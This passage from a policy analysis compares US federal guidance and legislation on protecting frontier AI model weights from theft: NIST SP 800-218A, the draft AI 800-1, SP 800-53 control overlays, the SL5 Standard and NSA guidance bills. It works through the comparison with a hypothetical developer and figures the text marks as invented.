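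PS.1.3 lists encryption, cryptographic hashes, digital signatures, multi-party authorization and air-gapped environments as examples of additional measures. Hashes and signatures only reveal tampering. The other measures vary widely in cost, and a developer that encrypts its weights and one that keeps them in an air-gapped environment could both say they follow PS.1.3.

None of the four tasks includes a limit on outgoing data or a deadline for responding to an alert. Someone could transfer Larkfield's weights out over a fast connection in 27 minutes, so an alert read the next morning would help only with the investigation.

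The priority ratings rank tasks by importance and do not set levels of protection. A task rated High is critically important compared with the others, regardless of how strictly the developer carries it out. Booth and colleagues call their work "not a checklist to follow" and expect organizations to set their own priorities after weighing risk, cost, feasibility and applicability.

The guidance covers development, from collecting data to training, fine-tuning and evaluation, but not deployment or operation. At Larkfield, it applies to the first data center, where the company trains its model. But Booth and colleagues recommend restricting direct access to weights wherever they are stored or run, which would be sensible in the other two centers too. For other security measures in those centers, Larkfield would have to use the NSA's sheet.

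### The theft objective in AI 800-1

The first draft of AI 800-1, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), starts from the harm people could do by misusing a model. The revoked order defined a dual-use foundation model as one that has at least tens of billions of parameters, is useful in many contexts, and performs well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon.

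The draft has seven objectives, and the third is to manage the risk of model theft. "Theft" here includes taking code or other information that would substantially help someone recreate the model. The advice amounts to three steps:

1. **Estimate who would want the model and whether they could get it.** The developer lists threat profiles, each with a dangerous capability, an actor who might exploit it, and what that actor might do. It then assesses the risk of theft by each actor, taking into account resources, motivation, tactics and sophistication. It should also consider malicious insiders and test attacks on its own systems.
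2. **Compare the risk with a limit.** Before developing a more capable model, the company combines the model's expected capabilities with the probability of theft. If the result exceeds the limit the company has set for itself, it should adjust or halt development until the risk is back within that limit.
3. **Maintain enough security to prevent theft.** Recommended measures include protection against large outgoing transfers, defenses against extraction attacks, and limits on employees' access to the weights. Security should increase with the danger the model poses and with how much the developer relies on secrecy to contain that danger.

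The comparison comes before development because a thief can steal a model even if the developer never releases it. Under a separate objective for deployment, a company should widen access to a model only when the risk of misuse is under control.

### Two companies, one objective

Suppose Larkfield and a hypothetical rival, Ashdown AI, are each about to train a model that is very good at finding security flaws in software. The models are equally capable, and the companies' security is equally strong. Each company decides to tolerate at most a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that a thief will use its model in a serious attack.

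Larkfield worries about a leading state group. Ashdown plans for criminals instead, because it reasons that a leading state group already has excellent hackers and would gain little from the model. It also thinks criminals could do almost as much damage with models whose weights are already public. The draft gives some support to this reasoning, since it recommends comparing a model with the other resources available to an attacker.

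| Estimate (all figures invented) | Larkfield | Ashdown |
|---|---|---|
| Main attacker | State group | Criminals |
| Chance of theft in a year | 10% | 2% |
| Chance that a theft leads to a serious attack | 5% | 1% |
| Combined risk | 1 in 200 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Decision | Halt | Continue |

Larkfield has to wait until it can cut the chance of theft from 10 percent to 2 percent, which might take years and cost a great deal. Ashdown can start training at once, and by its own figures it could let its chance of theft rise to 10 percent.

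Both companies have followed the objective. NIST left them to decide which attackers matter, how likely each is to succeed, how much damage would follow, how much risk is acceptable and which measures are enough. It didn't require numbers, so Ashdown could have written "low" in every row. An auditor could check that each company had made and recorded an assessment, but would have no federal figure to compare it with.

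### Why NIST does not say how much security is enough

Neither draft specifies how much security is enough. The closest guidance is in an appendix on hacking in the January 2025 draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). Because people who want a model for hacking may well be able to hack the developer to get it, the institute advises developers to consider whether their security would keep out the attackers they have identified, "potentially up to and including nation-state threat actors". It does not specify whether those actors are OC4 or OC5.

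Another appendix, on chemical and biological weapons, distinguishes among states, organized violent groups, lone scientists and amateurs. It suggests assessing how well each group could acquire materials and use AI models, including its potential to steal weights. It does not match any of these attackers to a set of security measures.

NIST offers its practices as examples and lets each company meet the objectives in the way it considers appropriate and proportionate. A developer's size and resources may affect how it carries out the practices. NIST allows this flexibility because it considers methods for managing misuse "still nascent" and best practices for evaluating capabilities and measuring risks unsettled. A model's dangerous capabilities are hard to predict before training, and testers may lack a real attacker's time, infrastructure or specialist knowledge. The danger also depends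 on factors outside the model, such as attackers' motives and society's defenses.

This reasoning applies to misuse in general, and the institute gives no separate explanation for theft. It is a good reason not to assign models to protection levels, because that requires knowing how dangerous each model is. It is a weaker reason for not describing the attackers, since RAND had already done so without measuring any model, and both drafts cite its report in their notes on attackers' sophistication. NIST could have included RAND's attacker classes as an option and still let companies choose among them, which would at least have required Ashdown to say that it was planning for OC3.

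### What changed in the second draft

According to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, more than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society commented on the July 2024 draft. The revision added the two appendices on specific dangers and one on measuring misuse risk. It put more emphasis on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what attackers can already do. It also included more advice for other companies in the supply chain. Cloud providers, for example, can protect the weights they host and work with developers to match that protection to the risk.

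The theft objective changed too, mostly in ways that give developers more room.

| Topic | July 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Title | "Manage the risks of model theft" | "Protect the model from unauthorized access (if necessary)" |
| Limit on risk | The company defines a threshold for each threat profile | The company considers its general tolerance for risk |
| Halting development | A separate practice, with a comparison before development | One recommendation among five on security |
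| Strength of security | Proportionate to the risk of misuse | Commensurate with risk, "to the extent possible" |
| Insiders | Limit access to weights | Limit access or require two people |
| Sharing information | With independent recipients who can hold the company to account | With other developers, deployers and others, "as appropriate" |

The words "if necessary" add little, because the earlier text already limited the objective to cases where preventing theft was necessary to manage misuse. They do make it clearer that a developer that publishes its weights can skip the objective, and NIST said it had revised the draft to make it more useful to such developers. The change to the limit on risk is more important, because an outsider could have compared Larkfield's decisions with its written thresholds but would find it much harder to compare them with a general tolerance.

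The revision also separates unauthorized access, such as a break-in, from unauthorized use, such as breaking the terms of service. A paying customer who distills Larkfield's model seems to fall under unauthorized use, and so outside the theft objective. But the glossary's definition of unauthorized access includes obtaining, without permission, information that substantially helps someone recreate a model's dangerous capabilities, which could cover distillation. A developer should plan for distillation whichever category it falls under.

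Some of the criticism was that the draft asked for more than anyone knew how to do. SIIA, a trade association for software and information companies, wanted the institute to label practices "aspirational" where technical guidance was lacking. It also objected that the draft treated all dual-use models alike. The institute added a note conceding that some objectives may be hard to achieve fully with current science. SIIA's point about missing guidance applies well to the theft objective, which calls for "sufficient" security but gives no way to tell when a company has reached it.

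Other commenters concentrated on what happens after release. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) recommended a way to report misuse incidents and more attention to systems in which several AI agents interact. The AI Alliance said NIST had adopted many of the group's recommendations. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) praised the revision, including its greater detail on timelines.

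### An unfinished draft and a changing institute

Comments on the second draft of AI 800-1 closed on 15 March 2025, and NIST does not appear to have published a final version by December 2026. Werner's *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (2024), as updated in March 2026, still called it a draft and described the project as active as of August 2025. Policies and contracts that cite AI 800-1 should therefore give the date of the draft, especially since the two drafts differ on thresholds and disclosure.

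The Commerce Department founded the US AI Safety Institute, which wrote the misuse-risk guidance, in 2023 under President Biden. Leading companies agreed to share details of their models with it voluntarily. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. The center lost two directors in 2026. The government hired and dismissed the first within days in April, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. The second, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, as Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head.

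By then the White House was already involved in running the center. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news website The Information, reports that about six months before October, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited the president's science adviser and the national cyber director to co-manage it. The administration also planned to have three senior officials from the center report to those two men. Critics told the Associated Press that political pressure might alter or mute the center's findings. Others argued that being closer to the president could bring it more prominence and money. The center's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

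The center has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems perform. It continues to write guidance, such as the October 2026 practices on AI agents, so it may still be able to finish AI 800-1, but its recent work has been on other problems.

### The six questions

| Question | SP 800-218A | AI 800-1, January 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Weights | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Scope | Partial: generative AI and dual-use models, during development | Partial: a size of "tens of billions" of parameters plus a loose test of danger |
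| 3. Attacker | No: theft is a listed threat, without a named thief | Partial: the company chooses, possibly including states |
| 4. Levels | No: the priorities rank tasks | No |
| 5. Compliance | Partial: whatever the parties to an agreement choose | Partial: the company's own records and optional test attacks |
| 6. Binds | Nobody | Nobody |

SP 800-218A is the easier of the two documents to turn into an obligation, because it is final and its tasks have stable numbers. It suggests that a buyer and a developer sign an agreement specifying who is responsible for each task and how each party will attest to its part. A bank buying access to Larkfield's model could demand PS.1.3, but it would do better to also set its own limits, such as a maximum number of people who can copy the weights, and require an outside test with a pass mark. NIST also plans to map both documents to SP 800-53, its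 main catalog of security controls, which should give contract writers more precise wording.

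## Building a control set from NIST's overlays for AI systems

NIST plans to provide that more precise wording in control overlays, which adapt its general security controls to particular kinds of AI system. One planned overlay is for AI developers. By early December 2026 NIST had not published a full draft of any of them, so a developer that wants one has to build it from the parts NIST has finished.

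### From a harm rating to a list of controls

The process starts with Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 199. An agency rates each system for the harm that would follow from a loss of confidentiality (the wrong people read the information), integrity (someone alters it) or availability (users can't get to it). Each rating is low if the harm would be limited, moderate if serious, and high if severe or catastrophic. The system's overall rating is the highest of the three, which NIST calls the high water mark. NIST uses the highest rating because one kind of failure usually leads to another.

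Suppose Larkfield applies FIPS 199 to its first data center, where it trains its model. It rates availability moderate, because a week's outage would be expensive but bearable. It rates confidentiality high, because theft of the weights could give a hostile state a dangerous model, and this makes the whole system high impact. Harm to other organizations and to the nation counts as well as harm to the owner, which is important for weights because people outside the company could suffer most of the damage.

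The rating determines the baseline. SP 800-53 is a catalog of more than a thousand controls, according to Secureframe's *What are the NIST 800-53 Baselines?*, and its companion SP 800-53B lists 149 of them for low-impact systems, 287 for moderate and 370 for high. These figures include enhancements, which strengthen a control and have their own number in brackets.

Many controls also have blanks for the organization to fill in. For example, SC-28, which is in the moderate and high baselines, requires an organization to protect stored information but lets the organization choose which information. If Larkfield filled the blank with "customer records", it could fully comply with SC-28 and still leave its weights unprotected on disk.

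Adapting a baseline is called tailoring. An organization can drop controls that do not apply to its system, substitute others that do the same job, fill in values the controls leave blank and add instructions (Pillitteri and Vassilev, 2025, *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI*). It can also add controls from the rest of the catalog. An overlay is tailoring done once for many organizations with similar systems. Overlays already exist for industrial control systems, high-performance computing, the government's high-value assets and national security systems, according to NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop* (2026). Anyone may write one, so an agency or a group of developers could produce an overlay for model weights without waiting for NIST.

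### The overlay project since August 2025

NIST proposed the AI overlays in a concept paper on 14 August 2025. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes the plan as a response to requests at an earlier workshop. The concept paper covered five use cases: generative AI, predictive AI, single AI agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. NIST hoped to publish a draft of the first overlay early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025, and said its use would be voluntary.

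In January 2026, NIST instead released an annotated outline with sample entries for the overlay on predictive AI. In that outline, NIST (2026) moved the target for the first full drafts to the third quarter of the fiscal year and expected to finish the series in 2027, "pending available resources". No draft had appeared when that quarter ended in June.

On 20 October 2026 NIST renamed the project from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) to Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS), as the president's September order required. NIST's earlier documents still use the old name. In early December the January outline was still the newest text on the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*.

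| Planned report | Subject | Most advanced text by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| IR 8605 | Overview and method | Annotated outline |
| IR 8605A | Using and fine-tuning predictive AI | Annotated outline with 11 sample controls |
| IR 8605B | Adapting and using generative AI | Use case in the concept paper |
| IR 8605C | Security controls for AI developers | Use case in the concept paper |
| IR 8605D | Using AI agents, alone or in groups | Use case in the concept paper |

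NIST plans to release the developer overlay fourth. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, the overlay will map SP 800-53's controls to the practices in SP 800-218A and the draft AI 800-1, "resources pending". The project page lists model weights among the components that the series will cover. Larkfield could use the mapping to find which controls correspond to a practice such as storing weights separately from training data, but not to determine how strict those controls should be, because neither SP 800-218A nor the draft AI 800-1 specifies this.

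The outline gives some idea of how strict the finished overlays might be. NIST wrote it for organizations that use predictive AI, and its two examples are forecasting machine breakdowns and screening résumés. Of the 11 sample controls, five are already in the moderate baseline and six are additions. NIST added explanatory discussion to all 11 but changed no requirement's wording and filled in a blank in only one.

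That control is RA-5, on vulnerability scanning, which leaves blank how often to scan. NIST fills in the blank with scans at deployment, after significant changes to the model or its pipeline, and at "organization-defined intervals based on risk assessment", so the organization still has to set part of the schedule. The outline names 48 more controls that NIST might include, such as penetration testing, output filtering and the use of intelligence from all sources in risk assessment.

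NIST also assumed that users of the overlays have rated their AI systems moderate and already have the moderate baseline in place. It was unsure about this, and asked participants at its January 2026 workshop whether the moderate baseline captures the risks of AI systems. The assumption is reasonable for a résumé screener but would be a poor one for a frontier developer. If NIST kept it for the developer overlay, Larkfield would have to add controls from the high baseline, which has 83 more than the moderate one.

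NIST chooses controls using its own taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Each entry in the outline lists the identifiers of the attacks it is meant to counter. These identifiers come from the taxonomy's 2025 edition. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft of a new edition that concentrates on AI agents, with comments due by 18 December, so the overlay entries may need updating. The identifiers also refer to techniques, such as poisoning or extraction, which a criminal and an intelligence service might use with very different skill.

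### The Cyber AI Profile

NIST is developing the overlays alongside a broader document, the Cyber AI Profile (NIST IR 8596). It published a preliminary draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), on 16 December 2025. The profile is based on the Cybersecurity Framework, NIST's list of results that a security program should achieve, whereas an overlay lists controls for achieving them. The draft covers securing AI systems, using AI for defense, and resisting attackers who use AI. For each of these areas, it proposes a priority of 1, 2 or 3 for every result. These priorities, like those in SP 800-218A, are not protection levels. The draft's definition of AI is broad enough to include search engines. NIST held three online working sessions on the profile in April and May 2026. It has since renamed it the Cyber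 SI Profile, and in late 2026 was still reviewing comments. Larkfield could use the profile to organize its whole security program, but would need controls from SP 800-53 to protect the weights.

### One control, adapted for weights

Pillitteri and Vassilev set out a four-step method for the overlays: describe the use case, assess the risks that AI adds, choose and tailor controls for those risks, and compare them with the controls already in place. Larkfield can follow the method without an official overlay. Its use case is the training center, and the risk is that an intruder copies the weights over the network.

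The most relevant control is SC-7(10), Prevent Exfiltration, an enhancement of the general control on protecting a system's boundary. It requires the organization to prevent information from leaving without authorization and to test its ability to do this at a frequency it chooses. SC-7(10) is not in the low, moderate or high baseline, so Larkfield has to add it before adapting it.

NIST's outline also includes SC-7(10) as a sample control, but that version would not help Larkfield much. NIST applies it to deploying and maintaining a model and suggests that a leak may do less damage during development and training. A frontier developer's weights are worth stealing even before release, though NIST's suggestion may hold for a résumé screener. NIST's discussion is also mainly about attackers who extract information by using the application, not intruders who copy files. NIST would need to write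 a new entry for the developer overlay.

Larkfield's own version could look like this (the values are invented, apart from the limit, which follows RAND's SL4 benchmark):

| Element | Catalog text | Larkfield's version |
|---|---|---|
| What must not leave | Information | Model weights, whole or in part, including compressed copies and those saved during training |
| Where the control applies | The system's boundary | Every outgoing connection from the training center |
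| Strictness | Not specified | At most 100 gigabytes a year in total, enforced by hardware |
| Testing | At a frequency the organization chooses | Every three months and after each change to the network |
| Pass mark | None | Testers with an employee's login can't exceed the limit, and staff notice the attempt within an hour |

Only the testing frequency fills in a blank from the catalog. Everything else changes or adds to the requirement, which an overlay is allowed to do. The control is now specific enough that an engineer can build it and an auditor can determine whether Larkfield has met it.

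The same values would not work in the second center, where Larkfield serves its commercial customers, because the model's answers cross the same boundary. At four bytes per token, 100 gigabytes a year is only about 25 billion tokens, which a popular service could use up quickly. Larkfield might set a separate, higher limit on the connection to customers and keep the strict limit on everything else.

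In the last step, Larkfield compares its new list with what it already does. Pillitteri and Vassilev point out that organizations do not apply every control to every component. Larkfield may well have software that checks for unusual transfers from its office network but not from its training machines. A company-wide "yes" for SC-7(10) would then be misleading.

### Where an overlay could set levels

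An official overlay for developers could set graded requirements by choosing different controls for each level. For example, SC-7(10) might apply to every frontier model, and PE-19, which covers information leakage through electromagnetic signals, only to models that a leading state group would try to steal. The existing baselines mostly work this way. This approach is easy to audit because a control is either on the list or not, but it leaves developers to decide how strictly to carry out each control.

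Blank values can fix this. An overlay could keep one list of controls for everyone but require a test attack once a year at the lower level and every three months at the higher one. NIST could revise the values as attackers improve without rewriting the controls. But many controls have no blank where one is needed. SC-7(10), for example, has a blank for the frequency of tests but none for the amount of data that may leave, so NIST would have to add one. Someone would also have to justify each number, and RAND's experts disagreed sharply about limits on outgoing data.

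Another option is to write a separate overlay for each level, starting with a description of the attacker. The drafters can then check the whole set of controls against that attacker's likely routes, instead of adjusting controls one at a time. This would mean maintaining more documents, with much of the same content in each.

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which a nonprofit task force published as a preliminary draft in March 2026, is an overlay on SP 800-53 for a single security level, SL5. It is meant to defend against OC5, RAND's strongest class of attacker. The task force includes engineers from frontier developers, government security specialists and data center operators. It chose the overlay format because high-security organizations already use SP 800-53, and because an overlay shows only what SL5 adds to existing baselines.

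The draft covers requirements that take years to prepare, such as buildings and specialized chips. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. The draft's main protection for weights is the weight enclave, an isolated zone inside a network that has no outside connections. Each enclave must be in a single building, run only approved and signed code, and have a physical limit on outgoing data. Anything too large for the limit has to travel on encrypted drives, so Larkfield would have to move its 2 terabytes between centers that way. The task force concedes that training one model across several sites might become infeasible.

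The draft also shows the limits of an overlay. SP 800-53 has no direct equivalent for some of the construction rules, so the task force put them in a separate chapter based on the government's standards for rooms that hold highly classified information. The draft leaves each developer to decide which of its models need SL5, so a government that adopted it would still need a rule for making that decision.

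### Grading by harm or by attacker

FIPS 199 already sets such a rule for the government's own systems. Together with the three baselines, it gives federal systems protection levels graded by harm rather than by attacker.

A rating based on harm is more stable than one based on threats. A payroll system may do the same job for twenty years, while the groups trying to break into it, and their tools, change constantly. An agency also usually knows what its own systems do much better than it knows who might attack them, so it can rate thousands of systems without an intelligence briefing on each. When NIST released the baselines in 2020, MeriTalk reported the reasoning that every system is important but "some systems support functions that are more critical" to the country, and it makes sense to spend more on protecting those.

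Harm ratings also work when there is no attacker. The threats in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), the current edition of SP 800-53, include human error, natural disasters and structural failures alongside foreign intelligence entities. An agency has to plan for floods, for example, but can't rate them by budget or skill. Rating by harm and rating by attacker capability will often give similar results, because capable attackers tend to target the systems whose loss would do the most damage.

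The impact scale doesn't go high enough for model weights, though. Larkfield's training center would probably be rated high impact, the top rating, and so would those of all its serious competitors. A developer that might need to stop a crime syndicate with $1 million would start from the same 370 controls as one that might need to stop a state operation with $1 billion.

SP 800-53B lists several conditions that NIST's baselines, including the high one, do not address. Among them are insider threats and advanced persistent threats, which are skilled and well-resourced attackers who pursue a target over a long period. Where these conditions apply, NIST says an organization is likely to need additional controls from the catalog. They clearly apply to frontier developers, since RAND's upper levels are about insiders and state groups. An audit showing that Larkfield meets the high baseline would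 be good evidence of competent general security, but it would do little to show that a leading intelligence service could not steal its model.

Adding controls in this way works well for an agency that has access to intelligence and an official who must formally accept the remaining risk. A private developer that tailors its own baseline may be as optimistic about its attackers as Ashdown was, and nobody else has to approve its choice. An overlay for developers could settle which attackers to plan for across all of them, if NIST were willing to specify that.

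The six questions give the following results for the baselines, the January outline and the *SL5 Standard*.

| Question | SP 800-53B baselines | January 2026 outline | *SL5 Standard* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Weights | Partial: they count as information in the system | Partial: "model artifacts" and similar terms | Yes |
| 2. Scope | Partial: the owner judges the harm | Partial: organizations using predictive AI | Partial: the developer sets the thresholds |
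| 3. Attacker | No | No: it lists techniques | Yes: OC5 |
| 4. Levels | Yes, by harm | No | No: one level |
| 5. Compliance | Partial: NIST's general assessment procedures | Partial: the same procedures | Partial: the company's own security chief approves sites |
| 6. Binds | Agencies, and contractors running systems for them | Nobody | Nobody |

A rule could combine the two ways of grading, using harm to decide how much protection a model needs and an attacker to define what that protection must achieve. For instance, it could require a developer to meet an OC3 overlay if theft of a model would cause serious harm, and an OC4 overlay if the harm would be catastrophic. Federal agencies already know how to decide the level of protection based on harm. But NIST would have to write overlays that specify an attacker, and it has not published any for the project so far.

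## From the AI security playbook bills to the NSA's duty to publish guidance

Congress has been more willing than NIST to name an attacker. In December 2025 it required the NSA to publish guidance on defending AI technologies from theft by "nation-state adversaries". The requirement is what remains of a broader June 2025 proposal that would have had the NSA write an "AI Security Playbook" and study what it would take to build advanced AI inside a highly secure government environment.

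### The playbook in H.R. 3919

Two Republicans and two Democrats introduced the *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), or H.R. 3919, in the House on 11 June 2025. It would have required the NSA's director, acting through the AI Security Center, to develop strategies for protecting "covered AI technologies", meaning advanced AI systems that the director judged would pose a grave threat to national security if someone stole them. The bill's examples were systems that match or exceed human experts in areas such as biological weapons, hacking, persuasion or self-improvement. It set no qualifying test score, so Larkfield could not have worked out for itself whether its model was covered, and the director did not have to tell developers which models counted.

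The broad definition of theft included unauthorized copying of weights, architectures or core algorithmic insights, whether by hacking, through insiders or through "exploitation of public interfaces", which seems to cover distillation. It covered theft by nation states and "other highly resourced actors", which might have included large crime syndicates.

The playbook was to have five parts:

1. Weaknesses in AI data centers and at developers, especially those that ordinary computer systems do not share.
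2. The components and information that would help a thief most in developing such AI.
3. Strategies to detect, prevent and respond to cyber threats.
4. The levels of security, "if any", that would require substantial government involvement in developing or overseeing highly advanced AI.
5. An analysis of that involvement, including a hypothetical project to build covered AI in a highly secure government environment.

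The second part could have helped a developer decide what to protect first. For instance, Larkfield might have learned whether the NSA considers a short note on a new training method more useful to a foreign state than the weights of last year's model.

The fourth part came closest to graded protection levels. RAND had judged that SL5 would probably require help from the national security agencies, so the NSA could have borrowed RAND's scale and named SL5 as the level that requires such help. It could also have answered that no level does. From either answer, a developer would have learned who has to provide the security but not which level its own model needed. Under the bill, nothing in this part authorized or required regulation or enforcement.

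The NSA would have had to consider at least the protection of weights, staff vetting and security clearances, access control, counterintelligence and emergency plans for the hypothetical project. The bill would have given Congress an official description of such a project, which would be useful to have before a crisis forced a decision, but it did not approve or fund one.

H.R. 3919 would have required the NSA to review developers' security policies, interview experts, hold roundtables and visit AI facilities while preparing the playbook. The agency would also have had to work with a federally funded research center that had studied how to protect models from states, a description that fits RAND. Intelligence and detailed methods could go into a classified annex, but the playbook needed an unclassified part with general guidelines for companies. The director would have had to send the intelligence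 committees a progress report after 90 days and a final report, with a public version, after 270 days.

### From "playbook" to "guidance"

The House Intelligence Committee put the playbook into section 411 of its yearly intelligence bill, H.R. 5167, the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2025). The version it reported on 28 November 2025 kept the security levels and the hypothetical project, but gave the NSA 180 days for the first report and a year for the second. The Senate Intelligence Committee's bill had no playbook and would instead have had the AI Security Center set up a research test-bed for work with frontier AI firms (Senate Intelligence Committee, *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*, 2025).

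Two members of the Senate committee, Republican Todd Young and Democrat Mark Kelly, introduced the *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025* (S. 3202; U.S. Congress, 2025) on 19 November. FedScoop's *Lawmakers seek NSA playbook on AI security under bipartisan bill* and MeriTalk both described it as a playbook bill, but the word "playbook" does not appear in the text, which refers only to "guidance". The bill also omits the security levels and the government project.

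S. 3202 was stronger than H.R. 3919 on protecting model weights. H.R. 3919 counted the copying of weights as theft, but mentioned measures to protect them only in connection with the hypothetical project. S. 3202 required the guidance to include "procedures to protect model weights", along with staff vetting, network access control and counterintelligence measures. It also added sabotage and the AI supply chain, and required classified material for briefing service providers.

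### What became law

Congress enacted a shorter text on 18 December 2025, 29 days after Young and Kelly introduced their bill. It is *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (U.S. Congress, 2025). NDAA stands for national defense authorization act, the yearly law on defense policy, and the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2025) contains that year's intelligence act as its Division F. (The same defense act deals with AI companies that sell to the Pentagon in section 1513.)

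Section 6601 amends a provision from the year before, *FY2025 NDAA, Section 6504 ("Establishment of Artificial Intelligence Security Center")* (U.S. Congress), which gave the existing center a statutory basis. The center's original functions were to write guidance against techniques for manipulating AI systems or extracting information about them, to promote secure use of AI in national security systems and defense companies, and to do whatever else the director considered appropriate. The center could therefore already have written about theft by states, but it has been required to do so only since December 2025.

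| | H.R. 3919 | H.R. 5167, section 411 | S. 3202 | Section 6601 (law) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Playbook | Playbook | Guidance | Guidance |
| Model weights | Named | Named | Named | Not named |
| Attacker | States and other highly resourced actors | Same | Same, if foreign | "Nation-state adversaries" |
| Levels that need government involvement | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Study of a government project | Yes | Yes | No | No |
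| Contact with developers | Required | Required | Required | Optional |
| Unclassified version | Required | Required | Required | NSA's choice |
| Reports to Congress | 90 and 270 days | 180 days and one year | 180 and 365 days | None |

Three tasks from the bills survived. The NSA must identify vulnerabilities in advanced AI, focusing on problems specific to protecting it from theft or sabotage by nation-states. It must also identify the parts of the supply chain and development process that would help an adversary with its own AI work or give it a way to compromise American systems. Finally, it must identify strategies for dealing with cyber threats from nation-states. The wording is closer to S. 3202 than to the House bills.

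The final text omits the bills' definitions, so the NSA decides which AI technologies are "advanced" and whether distillation counts as theft. The agency could probably satisfy the text with a guide that was mostly about training data and suppliers and included only a page on model weights.

Under the enacted text, the NSA may collaborate with companies and researchers "on a voluntary basis" and may offer them computing resources, but it doesn't have to consult anybody. This matters too, because an agency that had never visited Larkfield's three data centers might recommend the same limit on outgoing data for all of them.

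The two intelligence committees gave no public reason for the cuts. Their joint *Explanatory Statement on the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (Senate Intelligence Committee) discusses the next section of the act, on how intelligence agencies use AI, but not section 6601. It instructs the executive branch to follow the directions in both committees' earlier reports, so the House Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), which accompanied the playbook version, may contain further directions. There is also a classified annex.

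### Whether the NSA has published the guidance

It is unclear whether the NSA has carried out this duty, and the law's wording makes it hard for outsiders to tell. Under Section 6601, the director "shall publish" the guidance, but may do so "at unclassified or classified levels" and chooses which agencies, researchers and companies should receive it. A classified document sent to a handful of companies with cleared staff might satisfy the law. Because the law sets no deadline, the NSA is never clearly late. The agency also doesn't have to report to the committees, so they have to ask whether it has published the guidance.

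Two public documents, the September 2026 advisory on distillation and the October 2026 practices on AI agents, overlap with the duty, but neither covers all three statutory tasks. An aide could ask the NSA whether it has issued guidance under section 6504(c)(3) and whether an unclassified version exists.

The center's statute has no expiry date, but Section 6504 lets the director close the center as early as December 2027, three years after enactment. At least six months before closing it, the director must send the intelligence committees a report explaining the decision. Closing the center would not repeal the duty to publish guidance, but because the law lists the guidance among the center's functions, the NSA could argue that the duty ended when the center closed.

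The law also places the center inside the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, a unit whose future became uncertain in the NSA's 2026 reorganization. If the NSA abolished that unit, Congress might need to amend the provision.

### The sponsors' reasons and the objections

Young argued that foreign adversaries are racing to steal advanced AI and that the bill would give the NSA "the tools and direction" to protect it. Kelly, also quoted by FedScoop, said that much of the country's defense, infrastructure and economy now relies on AI, and that "if it's vulnerable, we're vulnerable." He wanted the NSA to be able to spot attacks early.

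The argument about direction is stronger than the one about tools. The NSA was already publishing advice on AI security, but a statutory duty to write about theft by states makes it harder for the agency to drop the subject when its priorities change. The argument about tools is weakened by section 6601's lack of money and new powers over companies. Spotting attacks early would require information from developers' networks, which none of the four texts obliged developers to supply.

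Those who want the government to take responsibility for developers' security, as Feldman, Xiao and Dagher do, have reason to regret the loss of the government-project study in particular. Guidance can describe an intelligence service's capabilities, but only the state can provide some of the defenses, such as vetting staff against classified records. A developer wary of government control could object that even a hypothetical official plan for a secure government project would make it easier to take frontier work out of private hands. The House sponsors seem to have anticipated this worry when they ruled out any regulatory effect.

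However the law is drafted, the most useful advice about a foreign intelligence service depends on secrets about how that service operates. Guidance that leaves them out may add little to what RAND has published, but few of the engineers who need the guidance will be allowed to read a version that includes them. The earlier bills dealt with this by requiring or allowing a classified part alongside the public one, whereas section 6601 lets the NSA publish only one of the two.

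### The six questions

| Question | H.R. 3919 | S. 3202 | Section 6601 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Weights | Yes | Yes | Partial: "artificial intelligence technologies" |
| 2. Scope | Partial: the director's judgment of the danger | Partial: the same | Partial: "advanced" AI, without a definition |
| 3. Attacker | Partial: states and others with ample resources | Partial: the same, if foreign | Partial: states, with no stated resources |
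| 4. Levels | No: the NSA would have identified some | No | No |
| 5. Compliance | No | No | No |
| 6. Binds | Nobody: never enacted | Nobody: never enacted | Partial: only the NSA |

The term "nation-state adversaries" covers RAND's OC4 and OC5 categories, but also states with much weaker hackers, and the NSA could write its guidance for any of them. Without a new law, it could describe the attacker's staff, budget and starting access in the guidance, which nearly every federal document on model weights leaves out.

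### The bills for fiscal year 2027

The Senate's next intelligence bill, the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. Congress, 2026), or S. 4615, would keep the duty but muddle its numbering. Section 704 revives the research test-bed from the year before and would insert it as paragraph (3) of the center's functions, where the guidance duty now stands. The duty would move to paragraph (4), which is already taken. The rules on what the guidance must contain cite the duty by paragraph number, so they would then refer to the test-bed. The drafters appear to have worked from section 6504 as it stood before December 2025, and negotiators could easily correct the mistake. The bill would also direct the NSA to use computing resources provided under Executive Order 14110, which has been revoked.

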